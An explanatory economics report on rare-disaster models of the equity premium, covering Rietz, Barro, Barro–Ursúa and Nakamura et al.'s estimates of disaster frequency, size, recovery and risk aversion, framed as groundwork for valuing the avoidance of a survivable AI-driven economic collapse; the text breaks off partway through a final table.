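# Rare-disaster models of asset prices and the value of avoiding a survivable AI-driven economic collapse

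## The equity premium, rare disasters and the question about AI

In rare-disaster models of asset prices, investors face a small chance each year that a war, depression or other calamity will cut their country's consumption by a large fraction. Economists built these models to explain why company shares have earned so much more than government bills. Rietz (1988) proposed the first one in *The Equity Risk Premium*, and Barro (2006) revived the idea in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, using a century of data from 35 countries. In this literature, a rare disaster is usually a fall of at least 10 or 15 percent in a country's consumption or GDP per person. Because the models put a value on the losses investors fear, economists can also use them to estimate what people should pay to eliminate a risk. This report considers the risk of an economic collapse that artificial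 intelligence (AI) causes and humanity survives.

### The equity premium puzzle

The equity premium is the average return on shares minus the return on safe short-term government debt. *The Equity Premium* (Mehra and Prescott, 1985) measured it for the United States from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, the Standard and Poor's share index returned 6.98 percent a year and short-term, nearly riskless securities returned 0.80 percent, a premium of 6.18 percent. The standard error is 1.76 percentage points, so even ninety years of data give only a rough estimate. *The Equity Premium in Retrospect* (Mehra and Prescott, 2003) updated the figure to 6.92 percent for 1889–2000, but the premium was 3.92 percent up to 1933 and 8.93 percent afterwards. Barro finds an average of about 7 percent across the G7 countries.

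Shares are riskier than bills, so we would expect them to earn some premium. The puzzle is why the premium is so large.

An extra unit of consumption is worth less to people the more they already consume. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. They usually quantify it with constant relative risk aversion, a utility function in which the value of an extra unit, at consumption level c, is proportional to 1/c^γ. The exponent γ is relative risk aversion. Suppose a household's consumption drops from 100 to 50. An extra unit is then worth twice as much as before if γ = 1, four times as much if γ = 2, and sixteen times as much if γ = 4. Risk aversion is "constant" in the sense that these multiples depend only on the proportional drop, so they are the same for a household that drops from 1,000 to 500.

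An asset's worth therefore depends on when it pays. As Mehra and Prescott explain in their retrospective, people value a payoff more in bad times, when consumption is scarce, than in good times. Shares tend to pay in good times, so buyers offer less for them, and a lower price for the same dividends means a higher average return. The size of the increase depends on γ and on how severe the bad times are.

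Ordinary downturns in consumption are mild. American consumption per person grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 1889 to 1978, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percent. If γ is 4 and consumption comes in 3.6 percent below expectations, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 16 percent more than expected, whereas it would be worth sixteen times as much if consumption were half what was expected.

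Mehra and Prescott tested this in a model economy with one representative household and one productive asset, whose output the household consumes. Each year output either grows by 5.4 percent or shrinks by 1.8 percent, in a pattern that matches the mean, variability and year-to-year correlation of the American data. They searched over values of γ from zero to ten and all degrees of impatience, and kept the cases in which the riskless return fell between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium they could produce was 0.35 percent, which rose to 0.39 percent when they added more growth states. When they committed 90 percent of expected output to workers and other claimants, leaving shareholders with the remainder and all the risk, the premium rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

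Raising γ until the premium fits does not work in the standard model, because γ also sets how reluctant people are to shift consumption between dates. In a growing economy people expect to be richer later, and the higher γ is, the more they want to spend some of that future income now. It takes a high interest rate to stop them. At γ = 2 the model already implies a riskless return of at least 3.7 percent, against the 0.80 percent observed. (Later models give willingness to shift consumption its own parameter, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, written 1/θ.) Barro shows that with the calmer fluctuations of the years after 1954, the premium is 0.16 percent at γ = 4, and γ would have to be 175 for it to reach 7 percent. Most of the studies that Mehra and Prescott collected put γ between zero and two. Mehra and Prescott capped γ at ten, partly because a large enough γ lets the model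 generate almost any pair of equity and riskless returns.

### Rietz's crash and the reply to it

In Mehra and Prescott's model economies, growth is symmetric, above its average as often as below and by the same amounts. Rietz made growth asymmetric by adding a third state, a crash, to their model's good and poor years. A crash follows a normal year with a small probability and never happens twice in a row. Growth then returns to normal, but consumption does not jump back to its old path. An economy that loses half its output needs 38 years of average growth to regain its old level.

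A tiny probability of disaster can matter because the loss comes when consumption is most valuable. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing half of everything costs a shareholder only 0.05 percent a year on average. But at γ = 6.65, an extra unit of consumption is worth about a hundred times as much once consumption has halved, so the expected loss weighted by that value is about 5 percent a year. Rietz's full solution for these values gives a premium of 5.96 percent and a riskless return of 0.79 percent, both close to the American figures. The same fear of a crash keeps the riskless return low, because people will accept very little interest on an asset that survives one.

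Rietz worked through three sizes of crash. For each he looked for the values of γ that bring both returns near their historical averages.

| Fall in output during the crash year | Chance of a crash per year | γ that roughly fits both returns |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.0% | 9.8 |
| One quarter | 1.4% | 8.9 to 9.0 |
| One half | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| One half | 0.3% | 5.3 |
| About 98% | 0.01% | 1.6 |
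| About 98% | 0.1% | 1.0 |

He also argued that American shareholders earned compensation for a danger that happened not to materialise, which would explain why the record contains no such crash. That may well be right, but it makes the proposal hard to test on American data, because the sample that shows the high premium has no crashes in it.

Mehra and Prescott (1988) replied to Rietz in the same issue of the journal with *The Equity Risk Premium*, which reused his title and added a question mark to his subtitle, "A solution". They accepted that a crash state could raise the premium in the model, but they disputed its realism because it assumed one-year falls in consumption of 25 to over 98 percent, and the United States had never had one that large. *Solving the Equity Risk Premium Puzzle* (Kashyap, 2018), a review of the debate, reports that they also objected to risk aversion as high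 as 10.

The table shows why these complaints are stronger together than apart. Rietz could bring γ down to a comfortable level only by assuming a crash that has no precedent. His mildest crash requires a γ of about 9 or 10, and even that crash is harsh by American standards. By Rietz's own figures, consumption per person fell 22 percent over four years in the Great Depression. The middle case, a halving of output, requires a lower γ than the mildest crash but is further from historical precedent.

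For most of two decades, economists sided with the critics of Rietz's explanation or looked elsewhere for an answer. Barro (2005) called this neglect perhaps as puzzling as the premium itself in an earlier working paper, *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*. In the 2006 article, he attributed it to a belief that Rietz needed disasters more frequent and more severe than any on record. He therefore measured disasters across 35 countries over the twentieth century, and found a probability of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, with falls in GDP per person of 15 to 64 percent. In his calibrations, γ is 3 or 4.

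Barro's answer depends on two choices about what to count. He treats a fall that lasts several years as one event and records its total depth, reasoning that a country entering a major war already faces a likely large loss, however long the loss takes to arrive. He also pools countries, so the German or Japanese experience of the 1940s counts as evidence about the risks an American investor faces. Both choices are defensible, but they depart from the standard Mehra and Prescott applied, which was limited to single years in the United States. A reader who insists on that standard could remain unconvinced.

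### Willingness to pay, and a collapse that people survive

Risk aversion fitted in this way measures how much people dislike a disaster, which economists can express as willingness to pay (WTP). WTP is the largest share of consumption, w, that a society would give up now and in every later year to remove a risk. At that share, people are indifferent between their risky consumption path and a path without the risk on which they consume only (1 − w) of the total each year. Suppose consumption without the risk would be 100 this year and grow by 2 percent a year. A WTP of 10 percent means that people would accept 90 this year, 91.8 next year and so on for ever to remove the risk. This is a far bigger sacrifice than a single payment of 10. A policy that removes the whole risk is worth adopting if it costs less than w, while a policy that removes only part of the risk is worth less than w. Under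 constant relative risk aversion, w does not depend on how rich the society is, as long as the proportional losses are the same.

In a survivable AI-driven collapse, AI systems or their use cause a large fall in consumption per person, but humanity survives. For example, a cyberattack carried out with AI could knock out power and payment networks for months, or automated systems could start or widen a war. Barro's list of possible disasters includes financial crises, nuclear conflict, asteroid collisions and avian flu, but not AI. However, his model doesn't specify what causes a disaster. It represents disasters by a yearly probability p and a fraction lost b, where b = 0.3 means a 30 percent fall, which makes it tempting to apply the model to AI as well.

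The definition excludes ordinary recessions, slower growth and extinction. An ordinary recession cuts consumption by a few percent, well short of the 10 or 15 percent threshold. When growth slows, consumption may keep rising, but by less than it otherwise would. Some economists do count long slowdowns as depressions, and Barro mentions New Zealand and Switzerland from the 1970s to the 1990s as cases. But the equity premium in his model does not depend on the trend rate of growth, so it can't be used to measure how much investors fear a slowdown. Extinction ends consumption altogether and leaves nobody for whom an extra unit could be worth sixteen times as much. Putting a monetary value on it requires a view about how much people's continued existence is worth.

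Prominent economic models of AI risk, including Charles Jones's, weigh much greater prosperity against human extinction. They leave out the losses in between, such as an AI-driven catastrophe in which a society survives but loses a third of its consumption. Rare-disaster models describe losses of that size.

An economist estimates p by counting past disasters and estimates the distribution of b from their depths, then finds the γ at which the asset-pricing model reproduces the observed equity premium. These three inputs determine the WTP. In Rietz's results, the γ that fits the data falls as crashes become more likely, so anyone who overestimates p will underestimate γ, and the two errors tend to offset each other in a WTP for removing the historical risk. No AI-driven collapse has happened, so its probability has to come from something other than a count of past cases, while γ, and perhaps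 the distribution of b, still comes from wars and depressions. An error in γ therefore affects the WTP for avoiding an AI-driven collapse without a linked error in the probability to offset it.

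## How often consumption has collapsed, how far, and how much came back

Estimates of p and b depend on which past collapses are counted. In 2006, Barro used Angus Maddison's historical estimates of GDP for 20 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), eight countries in Latin America and seven in Asia. He counted all the falls of at least 15 percent in GDP per person over consecutive years of the twentieth century, and found 60. Dividing 60 by 3,500 country-years (35 countries for 100 years each) gives p = 1.7 percent a year. The falls average 29 percent. Twenty-four were at least 30 percent, and ten of those were at least 45 percent.

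World War II accounts for 18 of the 60 events, the Great Depression for 16, World War I for 13 and the Spanish Civil War for two. The other 11 are depressions in Latin America and Asia after 1945. Among the 20 OECD countries, only Switzerland and the United Kingdom have no event on the list.

These percentages compare the bottom of a slump with the last good year, so they leave out the growth people would otherwise have had. Barro also measured the falls against a trend of 2.5 percent growth a year. For example, an economy that shrinks by 35 percent over five years ends up 43 percent below that trend. Measured this way, the mean of the 60 falls is 35 percent instead of 29 percent.

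### From GDP to consumption

Investors in these models care about consumption, and wartime GDP is a poor guide to it because so much output goes to the military. Maddison's GDP figures also rely on guesswork for some of the worst years. He assumed that Belgian GDP moved in step with French GDP in both world wars, and he used a smooth trend for Mexico during its revolution and a straight line for German output from 1944 to 1946.

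*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa 2008) replaced many of these estimates and added new series for consumer spending. Its main samples cover consumption in 24 countries and GDP in 36, from as early as 1870 to 2006. Barro and Ursúa lowered the threshold to 10 percent and counted 95 consumption disasters and 152 GDP disasters, with mean sizes of 21.9 and 20.7 percent. Their p is 3.6 percent a year for consumption and 3.7 percent for GDP. *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Jin 2011) uses the same data with a few corrections and a threshold of 9.5 percent. Barro and Jin count 99 consumption disasters and 157 GDP disasters, with mean sizes of 21.5 and 20.4 percent, and their p is 3.8 percent a year for both.

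The choice of measure can matter more for a single country than for these averages. The table gives the percentage fall in four collapses, with dates from Barro's list.

| Collapse | GDP, Barro | GDP, Barro and Ursúa | Consumption, Barro and Ursúa |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1929–33 | 31 | 29 | 21 |
| France, 1939–44 | 49 | 41 | 58 |
| Germany, 1944–46 | 64 | 74 | 41 |
| Argentina, 1998–2002 | 21 | 22 | 25 |

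Germany had the deepest GDP collapse of the four, but consumption fell further in France than in Germany. In the United Kingdom, consumption fell by 17 percent in each world war while GDP rose slightly. Barro and Ursúa matched 112 contractions in consumption with contractions in GDP. In the 31 that hit countries at war, consumption fell by an average of 31.8 percent and GDP by 27.2 percent. In the other 81, consumption fell by 14.6 percent and GDP by 12.9 percent, but GDP fell more than consumption when they smoothed the data to remove measurement error. GDP figures therefore probably understate how far consumption falls in wars, while for peacetime slumps the two measures are about equally good.

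Consumer spending tends to overstate the fall in consumption during a disaster because it includes cars, furniture and other durable goods, which people go on using after they stop buying new ones. In the 28 disasters for which Barro and Ursúa could separate out durables, total spending fell by an average of 18.3 percent, and spending on everything except durables fell by 15.1 percent. The correction tends to be smaller in the deepest collapses, because durables were a small part of household budgets and purchases of them can't fall by more than 100 percent.

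### What the threshold does to p and b

The estimate of p doubled between the 2006 and 2008 papers mainly because Barro and Ursúa also counted falls of 10 to 15 percent. With the old threshold of 15 percent, their p is 2.2 percent for consumption and 1.9 percent for GDP. A smaller part of the increase comes from dividing the number of disasters by normal years only, where Barro had divided by all years. They excluded disaster years because a country already in a disaster can't enter one.

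A higher threshold always lowers p, and it raises the mean size because the mildest events drop out. The table shows this for consumption. Its last column is p times the mean size, which is the average loss per year from disasters above the threshold.

| Smallest fall counted | Disasters | p per year | Mean size | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 3.63% | 21.9% | 0.79% |
| 15% | 59 | 2.18% | 27.8% | 0.61% |
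| 20% | 36 | 1.29% | 34.5% | 0.45% |
| 30% | 20 | 0.70% | 43.1% | 0.30% |
| 40% | 11 | 0.38% | 50.6% | 0.19% |

A value of p therefore means nothing without its threshold, and it should be used only with the sizes from the same row. Combining the 3.63 percent in the top row with the 50.6 percent in the bottom row would more than double the average loss.

The choice of threshold is arbitrary, but it matters less for asset prices. In Barro and Ursúa's model, with γ at 3.5, all 95 disasters together produce an equity premium of 4.9 percent, and the 11 largest alone produce 3.7 percent. The result therefore depends mostly on a few catastrophes.

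Declines smaller than 10 percent may also be worth counting. *Disasters Everywhere*, a study of advanced economies since 1870, presents evidence that ordinary recessions are lopsided too and resemble "mini-disasters". In its simulations, even households with low risk aversion would give up about 15 percent of consumption to avoid such cycles. If that is right, any threshold leaves out losses that people would give up a lot to prevent.

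### Faults in the peak-to-trough method

All of these counts use the peak-to-trough method, which records the whole drop from the last good year to the lowest point as one disaster. The average consumption disaster took 3.6 years to reach the bottom, but the asset-pricing model treats it as an instantaneous jump.

Barro tested this simplification by giving disasters a fixed length in the model, and found that varying the length from zero to five years made little difference to the equity premium. Constantinides objected to packing several years of decline into one, and Julliard and Ghosh reached very different conclusions from Barro's when they used yearly consumption data. Barro and Jin call one version of this objection, that returns are yearly while disaster sizes are not, a "non-issue". However, Barro's test assumed that nobody in the middle of a disaster expects consumption to keep falling,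 and later work dropped that assumption.

When a war ends, GDP can fall even if consumption does not. American GDP per person fell by 28 percent from 1944 to 1947, according to Maddison, because the government stopped buying weapons, but consumers did not cut their spending. Barro left out this case and four similar ones in Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom. He was less sure about excluding Canada's decline after World War I, when he estimated that consumption per person fell by about 18 percent. Consumption data make such exclusions unnecessary. Barro and Ursúa's list of consumption declines includes Canada's fall to 1921, which they put at 20 percent, but not the American demobilisation.

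Missing data are a more serious problem, because countries tend to stop collecting statistics during the worst crises. Maddison has no figures for Indonesia from 1942 to 1948 or for Malaysia from 1941 to 1945. Barro and Ursúa dropped countries with such gaps, since a series that skips a war makes p look too low. But dropping a country also removes its recorded disasters. Their wider tables show that consumption fell by 45 percent in Austria in World War I, and by 44 percent in Austria and 64 percent in Greece in World War II. Neither country is among the 24 they use to estimate p and b for consumption.

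Barro's 60 disasters leave out collapses in countries whose records start too late. He mentions a 75 percent fall in Iraq's GDP per person from 1987 to 1991, and 25 falls of at least 15 percent in former Communist countries during the 1990s. The samples therefore probably contain too few very large disasters, which is one reason Barro and Jin fit a power-law curve to the disaster sizes rather than relying on the raw list.

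The estimate of p, the annual probability of a disaster, is also uncertain because it pools countries and periods with different risks. Barro and Ursúa estimate p for consumption at 2.9 percent in the OECD countries and 6.0 percent in the others. After World War II, they find only nine consumption disasters in the OECD, four of them in Iceland, and 29 elsewhere. The pooled estimate of 3.6 percent could easily be too high for a rich country today, unless rich countries had so few disasters after 1945 by luck.

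### Sixty events are not sixty independent draws

Forty-seven of Barro's 60 disasters belong to the two world wars and the Great Depression. When Germany invaded its neighbours in 1940, several countries entered a disaster for the same reason, so counting each as separate evidence about p, the probability of disaster, exaggerates how much we know.

Barro offers another way to count in a footnote. Since his model depends mainly on worldwide shocks, one could say that the century had three disasters, which puts p at 3 percent a year. The size of each disaster would then be an average across all countries, including the roughly half that had no fall of 15 percent or more. This gives a higher p and a lower b than his main count.

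It also makes p much less certain. If the 60 events were independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for p would run from about 1.3 to 2.2 percent a year. With three events in 100 years, it runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 percent. The real uncertainty is probably between these two, because countries also have disasters of their own and a world war doesn't harm every country equally. In World War II, French GDP per person fell by 49 percent and Danish by 24 percent. The list therefore gives a better estimate of how deep disasters are than of how often they begin.

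The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 may be a fourth world event behind the depressions in the data. In Marketplace (2009), Barro and his student attributed 13 of 158 GDP depressions to it, but its effects are hard to separate from those of World War I and the slump that followed the war.

### Are the losses permanent?

In Barro's model, as in Rietz's, an economy never returns to its old growth path after a disaster. Barro defends this assumption in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2007) with a statistic called the variance ratio.

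The variance ratio is the variance of growth over k years, divided by k times the variance of growth over one year. It stays near 1 at every k if all shocks are permanent, because they accumulate, but falls towards zero as k grows if the economy always returns to a fixed trend, because good and bad years eventually cancel out. Barro finds that across 19 OECD countries from 1870 to 2005, the ratio averages 1.22 at 20 years and 1.30 at 30 years, with medians of 1.00 and 0.96. The United States is the exception, with the lowest ratios of the 19, at 0.42 and 0.38. Cochrane had earlier found American ratios of 0.30 to 0.36 over 20 to 30 years, which suggests a strong pull back to trend in the United States.

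This is good evidence against a fixed trend that every economy returns to, but weaker evidence that disasters in particular are permanent, because the ratio combines every shock over more than a century. A country could regain half of what it lost in a war, drift away from its old trend for unrelated reasons, and still have a ratio near 1. Germany, which has the deepest GDP collapse in Barro and Ursúa's data, also has one of the lowest ratios, 0.68 at 20 years and 0.53 at 30.

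Barro and Ursúa roughly allowed for recovery by smoothing each series and counting falls in the smoothed trend, which gives less weight to short slumps. This reduced the number of consumption disasters from 95 to 43 and p to 1.7 percent, while the mean size rose slightly to 23.2 percent.

### A model in which countries recover

*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa (2010), models the logarithm of a country's consumption as the sum of potential consumption, a disaster gap and passing noise. Potential consumption is the level to which the country would return once a disaster had worn off, and the disaster gap is how far disasters have pushed consumption from that level. The estimates below come from the paper's 2012 revision.

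A disaster in the model works as follows.

1. Each year there is a 3.7 percent chance that a world disaster begins. If one does, a country that is not already in a disaster enters one with a probability of 62 percent. In any other year its chance is 0.6 percent. Overall, p is 2.8 percent a year.
2. A country in a disaster has an 83.5 percent chance of remaining in it the next year. The average disaster therefore lasts about six years and the median one four.
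3. Each disaster year brings a short-run shock and a permanent shock. The short-run shock can only lower consumption and averages −0.111, or about 11 percent. The permanent shock changes potential consumption and averages −0.025. It can be positive, since a crisis may lead to better institutions.
4. Half of the gap carries over from one year to the next, so this year's gap is 0.5 × last year's gap + the short-run shock − the permanent shock.

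Suppose a disaster lasts six years and every shock is average. Log potential consumption falls by 6 × 0.025 = 0.15. Actual consumption falls further, opening a gap below potential of 0.086 in log terms in the first year. Each year after that, half of the gap closes and a new shock adds 0.086, so the gap approaches 0.17 by the sixth year. In total, log consumption falls by 0.32, or 27 percent. When the disaster ends, the gap halves every year and is nearly gone after four years. Consumption remains 14 percent below where it would have been without the disaster, so about half of the fall was temporary.

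Nakamura and colleagues fitted the model to 2,685 yearly observations from 24 countries, starting in 1890 or later. They assumed that disasters follow the same probabilities everywhere and at all times, but let ordinary growth and volatility differ between countries. To check that their method didn't find disaster risk where there was none, they ran it on artificial data without disasters. The resulting equity premium was most likely below 1 percent.

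Nakamura and colleagues estimate the annual probability of a world disaster at 3.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without a world disaster is about one in ten, so the calm after 1945 is only modest evidence that the danger has declined. The absence of an American disaster since the 1930s is even weaker evidence, because they calculate a 60 percent chance that at least one of 24 countries would be that fortunate.

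One study identifies 53 disaster episodes. At its lowest, consumption averaged 29 percent below trend, and the lasting loss averaged 14 percent, though individual cases differ enormously.

| Episode | Largest shortfall | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1940–45 | 56% | 7% |
| Netherlands, 1940–52 | 55% | 10% |
| Germany, 1940–50 | 48% | 35% |
| Japan, 1940–52 | 61% | 41% |
| South Korea, 1940–60 | 58% | 48% |
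| Chile, 1972–87 | 58% | 56% |
| United States, 1930–35 | 26% | 14% |
| Argentina, 2000–04 | 10% | 1% |

France and Chile had about equally deep shortfalls, but France recovered nearly all of what it lost and Chile almost none. The Argentine figure is surprisingly small given the 25 percent fall that Barro and Ursúa measured. This is probably because Argentine consumption is so volatile in normal times that the model attributes most of the fall to ordinary shocks.

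The lasting losses also depend on what counts as a recovery. Nakamura and colleagues allow each country's growth trend to change in 1946 and again in 1973. For Japan they estimate trend growth of 0.5 percent a year before 1946, 7.5 percent from 1946 to 1972 and 2.2 percent afterwards. This treats most of the Japanese boom as a new, faster trend rather than as recovery. Counting the boom as catch-up after the war would put the lasting loss well below 41 percent. However, no similar boom followed World War I or the Great Depression, so fast growth does not regularly follow disasters, which supports their approach.

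The estimated share of the fall in consumption that is later reversed changed between drafts of the same paper. In an early draft, Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues (2008) estimated that about a third of the average fall was reversed. Barro, Nakamura and colleagues (2009) raised this to more than half, and the published article, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), puts it at roughly half. Cerra and Saxena, who studied 190 countries from 1960 to 2001, found partial recovery after civil wars but none after financial crises or political shocks. One half is a reasonable average for the disasters in the published article's sample, but it is a poor prediction for any particular disaster and may not hold for a collapse with a new cause such as AI.

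### What recovery does to risk aversion

If disasters are partly temporary, investors fear them less, so they must be more risk-averse to demand the premium they do. Nakamura and colleagues aim to match an equity premium of 4.8 percent, the average across countries after removing the extra risk from company debt. They set the intertemporal elasticity of substitution at 2, which means people shift consumption between dates quite readily, and need a risk aversion (γ) of 6.4, with a 90 percent probability interval of 5.3 to 7.8. If government bills can also lose part of their value in a disaster, usually through inflation, γ has to be 7.5.

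They then removed the realistic features from the model to see how much each one matters. With permanent losses that still unfold over several years, a γ of 4.4 is enough. With permanent, instantaneous losses, as in Barro's model, γ is 3.0. The difference supports the critics of the instant jump. In the model, share prices crash when a disaster begins, but consumption reaches its lowest level years later, so the loss on shares comes before money is most valuable. People who expect worse years ahead also want to save, which raises demand for shares and limits the fall in their price. Barro's test with longer disasters left out this expectation.

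Nakamura and colleagues also translate their results into the simpler model. With p at 2.8 percent and γ at 6.4, a single permanent fall of 27 percent would generate the same premium as their full set of long, partly reversed disasters. The equivalent fall in Barro and Ursúa's calibration, with p at 3.6 percent and γ at 3.5, is 40 percent. Treating every historical fall as permanent therefore makes disasters look more harmful than they were, which raises estimated willingness to pay, and makes people look less averse to them, which lowers it.

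## How the equity premium yields an estimate of risk aversion

The γ that reproduces the observed equity premium depends on the model, so the same history of wars and depressions can yield a γ of 3, 4 or 6.4. The simplest model that can reproduce the premium is in Barro's 2007 paper, which became a journal article in 2009.

### An economy that eats all its output

The economy consists of a fixed number of fruit trees, a device Robert Lucas introduced in 1978. People eat all the fruit, so consumption equals output, and nobody can save by planting more trees. A share is a claim on a tree's future fruit. Each year the logarithm of output changes by g + u + v:

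- g is steady growth of 2.5 percent a year.
- u is an ordinary shock. It averages zero and has a standard deviation, σ, of 2 percent, roughly what rich countries experienced after 1954.
- v is zero in most years, but with probability p a disaster strikes and output falls by the fraction b.

Barro estimates p and b from his 60 falls in GDP, which give a p of 1.7 percent and an average b of 0.29. The chances are the same every year, whatever has happened before, so the price of a tree is always the same multiple of its current crop. A disaster that destroys 40 percent of the crop therefore also takes 40 percent off the price.

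Suppose an investor borrows at the riskless rate to buy shares. In a year without a disaster, the shares earn x more than the interest on the loan. In a disaster they lose the fraction b, at a time when an extra unit of consumption is worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as before. With b = 0.4 and γ = 4, that multiple is 7.7. Ignoring ordinary shocks for the moment, the investor breaks even when the gain in normal years pays for the expected loss, weighted by this multiple:

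x = p · b · (1 − b)^(−γ)

If x were any higher, people would buy more shares and push up the price until x fell back. Over the long run shares earn less than x, because disasters do happen and cost shareholders p · b a year on average. The premium is the difference:

p · b · [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

As Barro and Jin explain, this multiplies the loss on shares by the extra value of consumption in a disaster. Since disasters vary in size, the model averages over all of them, which the formula below writes as E. Ordinary shocks add γσ², because shares also dip a little whenever consumption does. Multiplying out the bracket gives Barro's version:

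premium = γσ² + p · [E(1 − b)^(−γ) − E(1 − b)^(1−γ) − E(b)]

At γ = 4, the three averages for Barro's disasters are 7.69, 4.05 and 0.29:

premium = 4 × 0.02² + 0.017 × (7.69 − 4.05 − 0.29) = 0.0016 + 0.0570 = 0.0586

This is about 5.9 percent a year. Ordinary fluctuations supply only 0.16 points of it.

In a country that never had a disaster, the measured premium would be about half a percentage point higher, because shareholders would collect x without the average loss of p · b. So in this model, Rietz's suggestion that American shareholders were lucky can explain only a small part of their high returns. Most of the premium compensated them for bearing the risk of disaster, whether or not one came.

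Using only the average disaster size understates the disaster part of the premium. If every disaster were the average fall of 29 percent, that part would be 1.4 percent instead of 5.7 percent. To get 5.7 percent from disasters of a single size, each would have to be a fall of about 42 percent.

The premium also depends heavily on γ. The table uses Barro's values for p, b and σ.

| γ | Value of an extra unit once consumption halves | Equity premium |
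|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times as much | 5.9% |
| 3.5 | 11 times as much | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 times as much | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 0.3% |

The premium more than doubles between γ = 3 and γ = 4, so even a rough measurement of it narrows γ to a fairly small range, provided the assumed values of p and the disaster sizes are right.

### Allowing for company debt and unsafe bills

Across 11 OECD countries from 1880 to 2005, Barro finds an average return after inflation of 7.4 percent on shares and 1.0 percent on government bills. This premium of 6.4 percent is not comparable to the model's 5.9 percent, because a share in the model is a claim on everything the economy produces, while real shareholders get what is left after their company has paid its lenders.

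The premium on a company's shares is larger than the premium on its assets when the company has borrowed. At about the recent American ratio of debt to equity, a company with assets of 150 has 100 from shareholders and 50 from lenders. If the assets earn 4.3 percent more than bills, the extra return is about 6.4 a year. The lenders receive only the bill rate, so all 6.4 goes to the shareholders, who earn a premium of 6.4 percent on their 100. Dividing the observed premium on shares by 1.5 therefore gives the premium on the assets. Barro gets 4.3 percent this way, and thinks the true figure is somewhat higher because a perfectly safe asset would probably pay less than bills do. Barro and Jin start from a premium of 7.3 percent in 17 countries and end up with about 5 percent. An asset premium of 4 to 5 percent implies risk aversion, γ, between about 3.5 and 3.8.

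The calculation assumes that the company survives the disaster. With debt at half the value of equity, the shares become worthless once the assets lose two-thirds of their value. The largest fall on Barro's list, 64 percent, is just under that limit, but Barro and Ursúa's estimate of 74 percent for German GDP exceeds it. Barro also points out that shares could be riskier than the debt ratio suggests if wages take up more of output in bad times. That would lower the target premium and therefore γ.

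Government bills cause a problem in the other direction, because they are not always safe in a disaster. During the Great Depression, bills returned an average of 7.5 percent a year after inflation, while shares lost 15.3 percent a year. In the five countries with usable data for World War II, bills lost 18.0 percent a year and shares lost 13.5 percent. Governments rarely refused to pay, but inflation destroyed much of the value of what they repaid. In 2006 Barro judged that 25 of his 60 disasters involved a partial default of this kind, and he assumed that bills lose as much as shares in 40 percent of disasters.

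Those disasters add nothing to the premium, because an investor would do no better in bills. At γ = 4, this assumption cuts the premium on assets from 5.9 to 3.6 percent. A 7 percent premium on the shares of an indebted company requires a γ of 4.3, compared with about 3.7 if bills were safe. The 2007 paper leaves out default, so its γ is probably a little too low.

### Why Barro separated risk from time

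Mehra and Prescott, Rietz, and Barro in his early work used a utility function in which the intertemporal elasticity of substitution must equal 1/γ, where γ is risk aversion. At γ = 4, the elasticity is only 0.25.

Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron observed that with γ above 1 this link leads to implausible predictions about share prices. In Barro's 2006 calibration, raising p from zero to 1.7 percent raises the price of shares from 9.7 to 19.6 times earnings. The risk of disaster makes people want to move from shares into safe assets, but it also makes them want to save more, and the second effect is larger when the elasticity is below 1. The model also predicts that faster expected growth lowers share prices. Economists usually expect the opposite in both cases, which requires an elasticity above 1. With this utility function, γ would then have to be below 1, and the premium would be less than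 0.3 percent.

Barro therefore adopted Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences (Epstein and Zin 1989; Weil 1990), which give each attitude its own parameter. In their standard form, a person's well-being this year, U, is calculated in two steps.

1. The person replaces the uncertain well-being of next year, U′, with a certain amount that would be equally good: m = [E(U′^(1−γ))]^(1/(1−γ)).
2. The person combines this amount with current consumption: U = [(1 − β) · C^(1−θ) + β · m^(1−θ)]^(1/(1−θ)), where β is the weight on the future and 1/θ is the intertemporal elasticity of substitution.

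Suppose next year's well-being is equally likely to be 100 or 50. A person would value this gamble the same as a certain 71 if γ is 1, or a certain 61 if γ is 4, whatever θ is. If θ equals γ, the preferences are the same as in the old model.

Surveys give some support for separating attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024) asked people to make hypothetical choices and concluded that how fast marginal utility falls depends on the kind of choice, such as whether it involves risk or time.

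The premium formula still holds after this change because the shocks in Barro's model are independent from year to year. A disaster makes the economy smaller but leaves its prospects otherwise unchanged. Barro shows that well-being then depends on current consumption raised to the power 1 − γ, so an extra unit after a disaster is still worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much. The elasticity affects only the rate at which people discount the future. A higher discount rate raises the returns on shares and bills equally, so the difference between them, the premium, does not change. This argument would not work in Nakamura and colleagues' model, where disasters last for years and partly reverse.

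Barro then had to choose an elasticity. Regressions of consumption growth on interest rates usually give estimates well below 1, but he argued that these are biased towards zero because interest rates also respond to changes in uncertainty. He preferred Jonathan Gruber's estimate of about 2, which Gruber obtained by comparing people who face different tax rates on their savings. An elasticity of 2 makes θ 0.5.

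The new preferences also removed some of the support for Barro's γ. In 2006, he had defended values of 3 and 4 partly by citing how countries' saving rates change as they develop, which seemed to fit a value between about 2 and 4. But saving is a choice about when to consume, so under the new preferences this evidence applies to θ, and it conflicts with his choice of 0.5 for θ.

### What the premium can and cannot identify

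The equity premium yields a γ only for a given p and a given set of disaster sizes. The premium is nearly proportional to p, so if disasters are more common than we think, γ must be lower. Barro gives an example. If γ is 3, p has to be 4.1 percent to produce the same 5.9 percent premium as γ = 4 does with p at 1.7 percent. He calls 4.1 percent unrealistically high, but he can only say so because he has counted disasters. Share prices alone would fit either pair. (Barro and Ursúa's p of 3.6 percent does not support the higher figure, because their threshold is lower.)

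The size of disasters matters even more. The table shows the combinations that give a 7 percent premium in Barro's 2006 model, after allowing for company debt and default on bills.

| Size of disasters | γ needed if p is 1.7% | p needed if γ is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25% | 10.0 | 13.9% |
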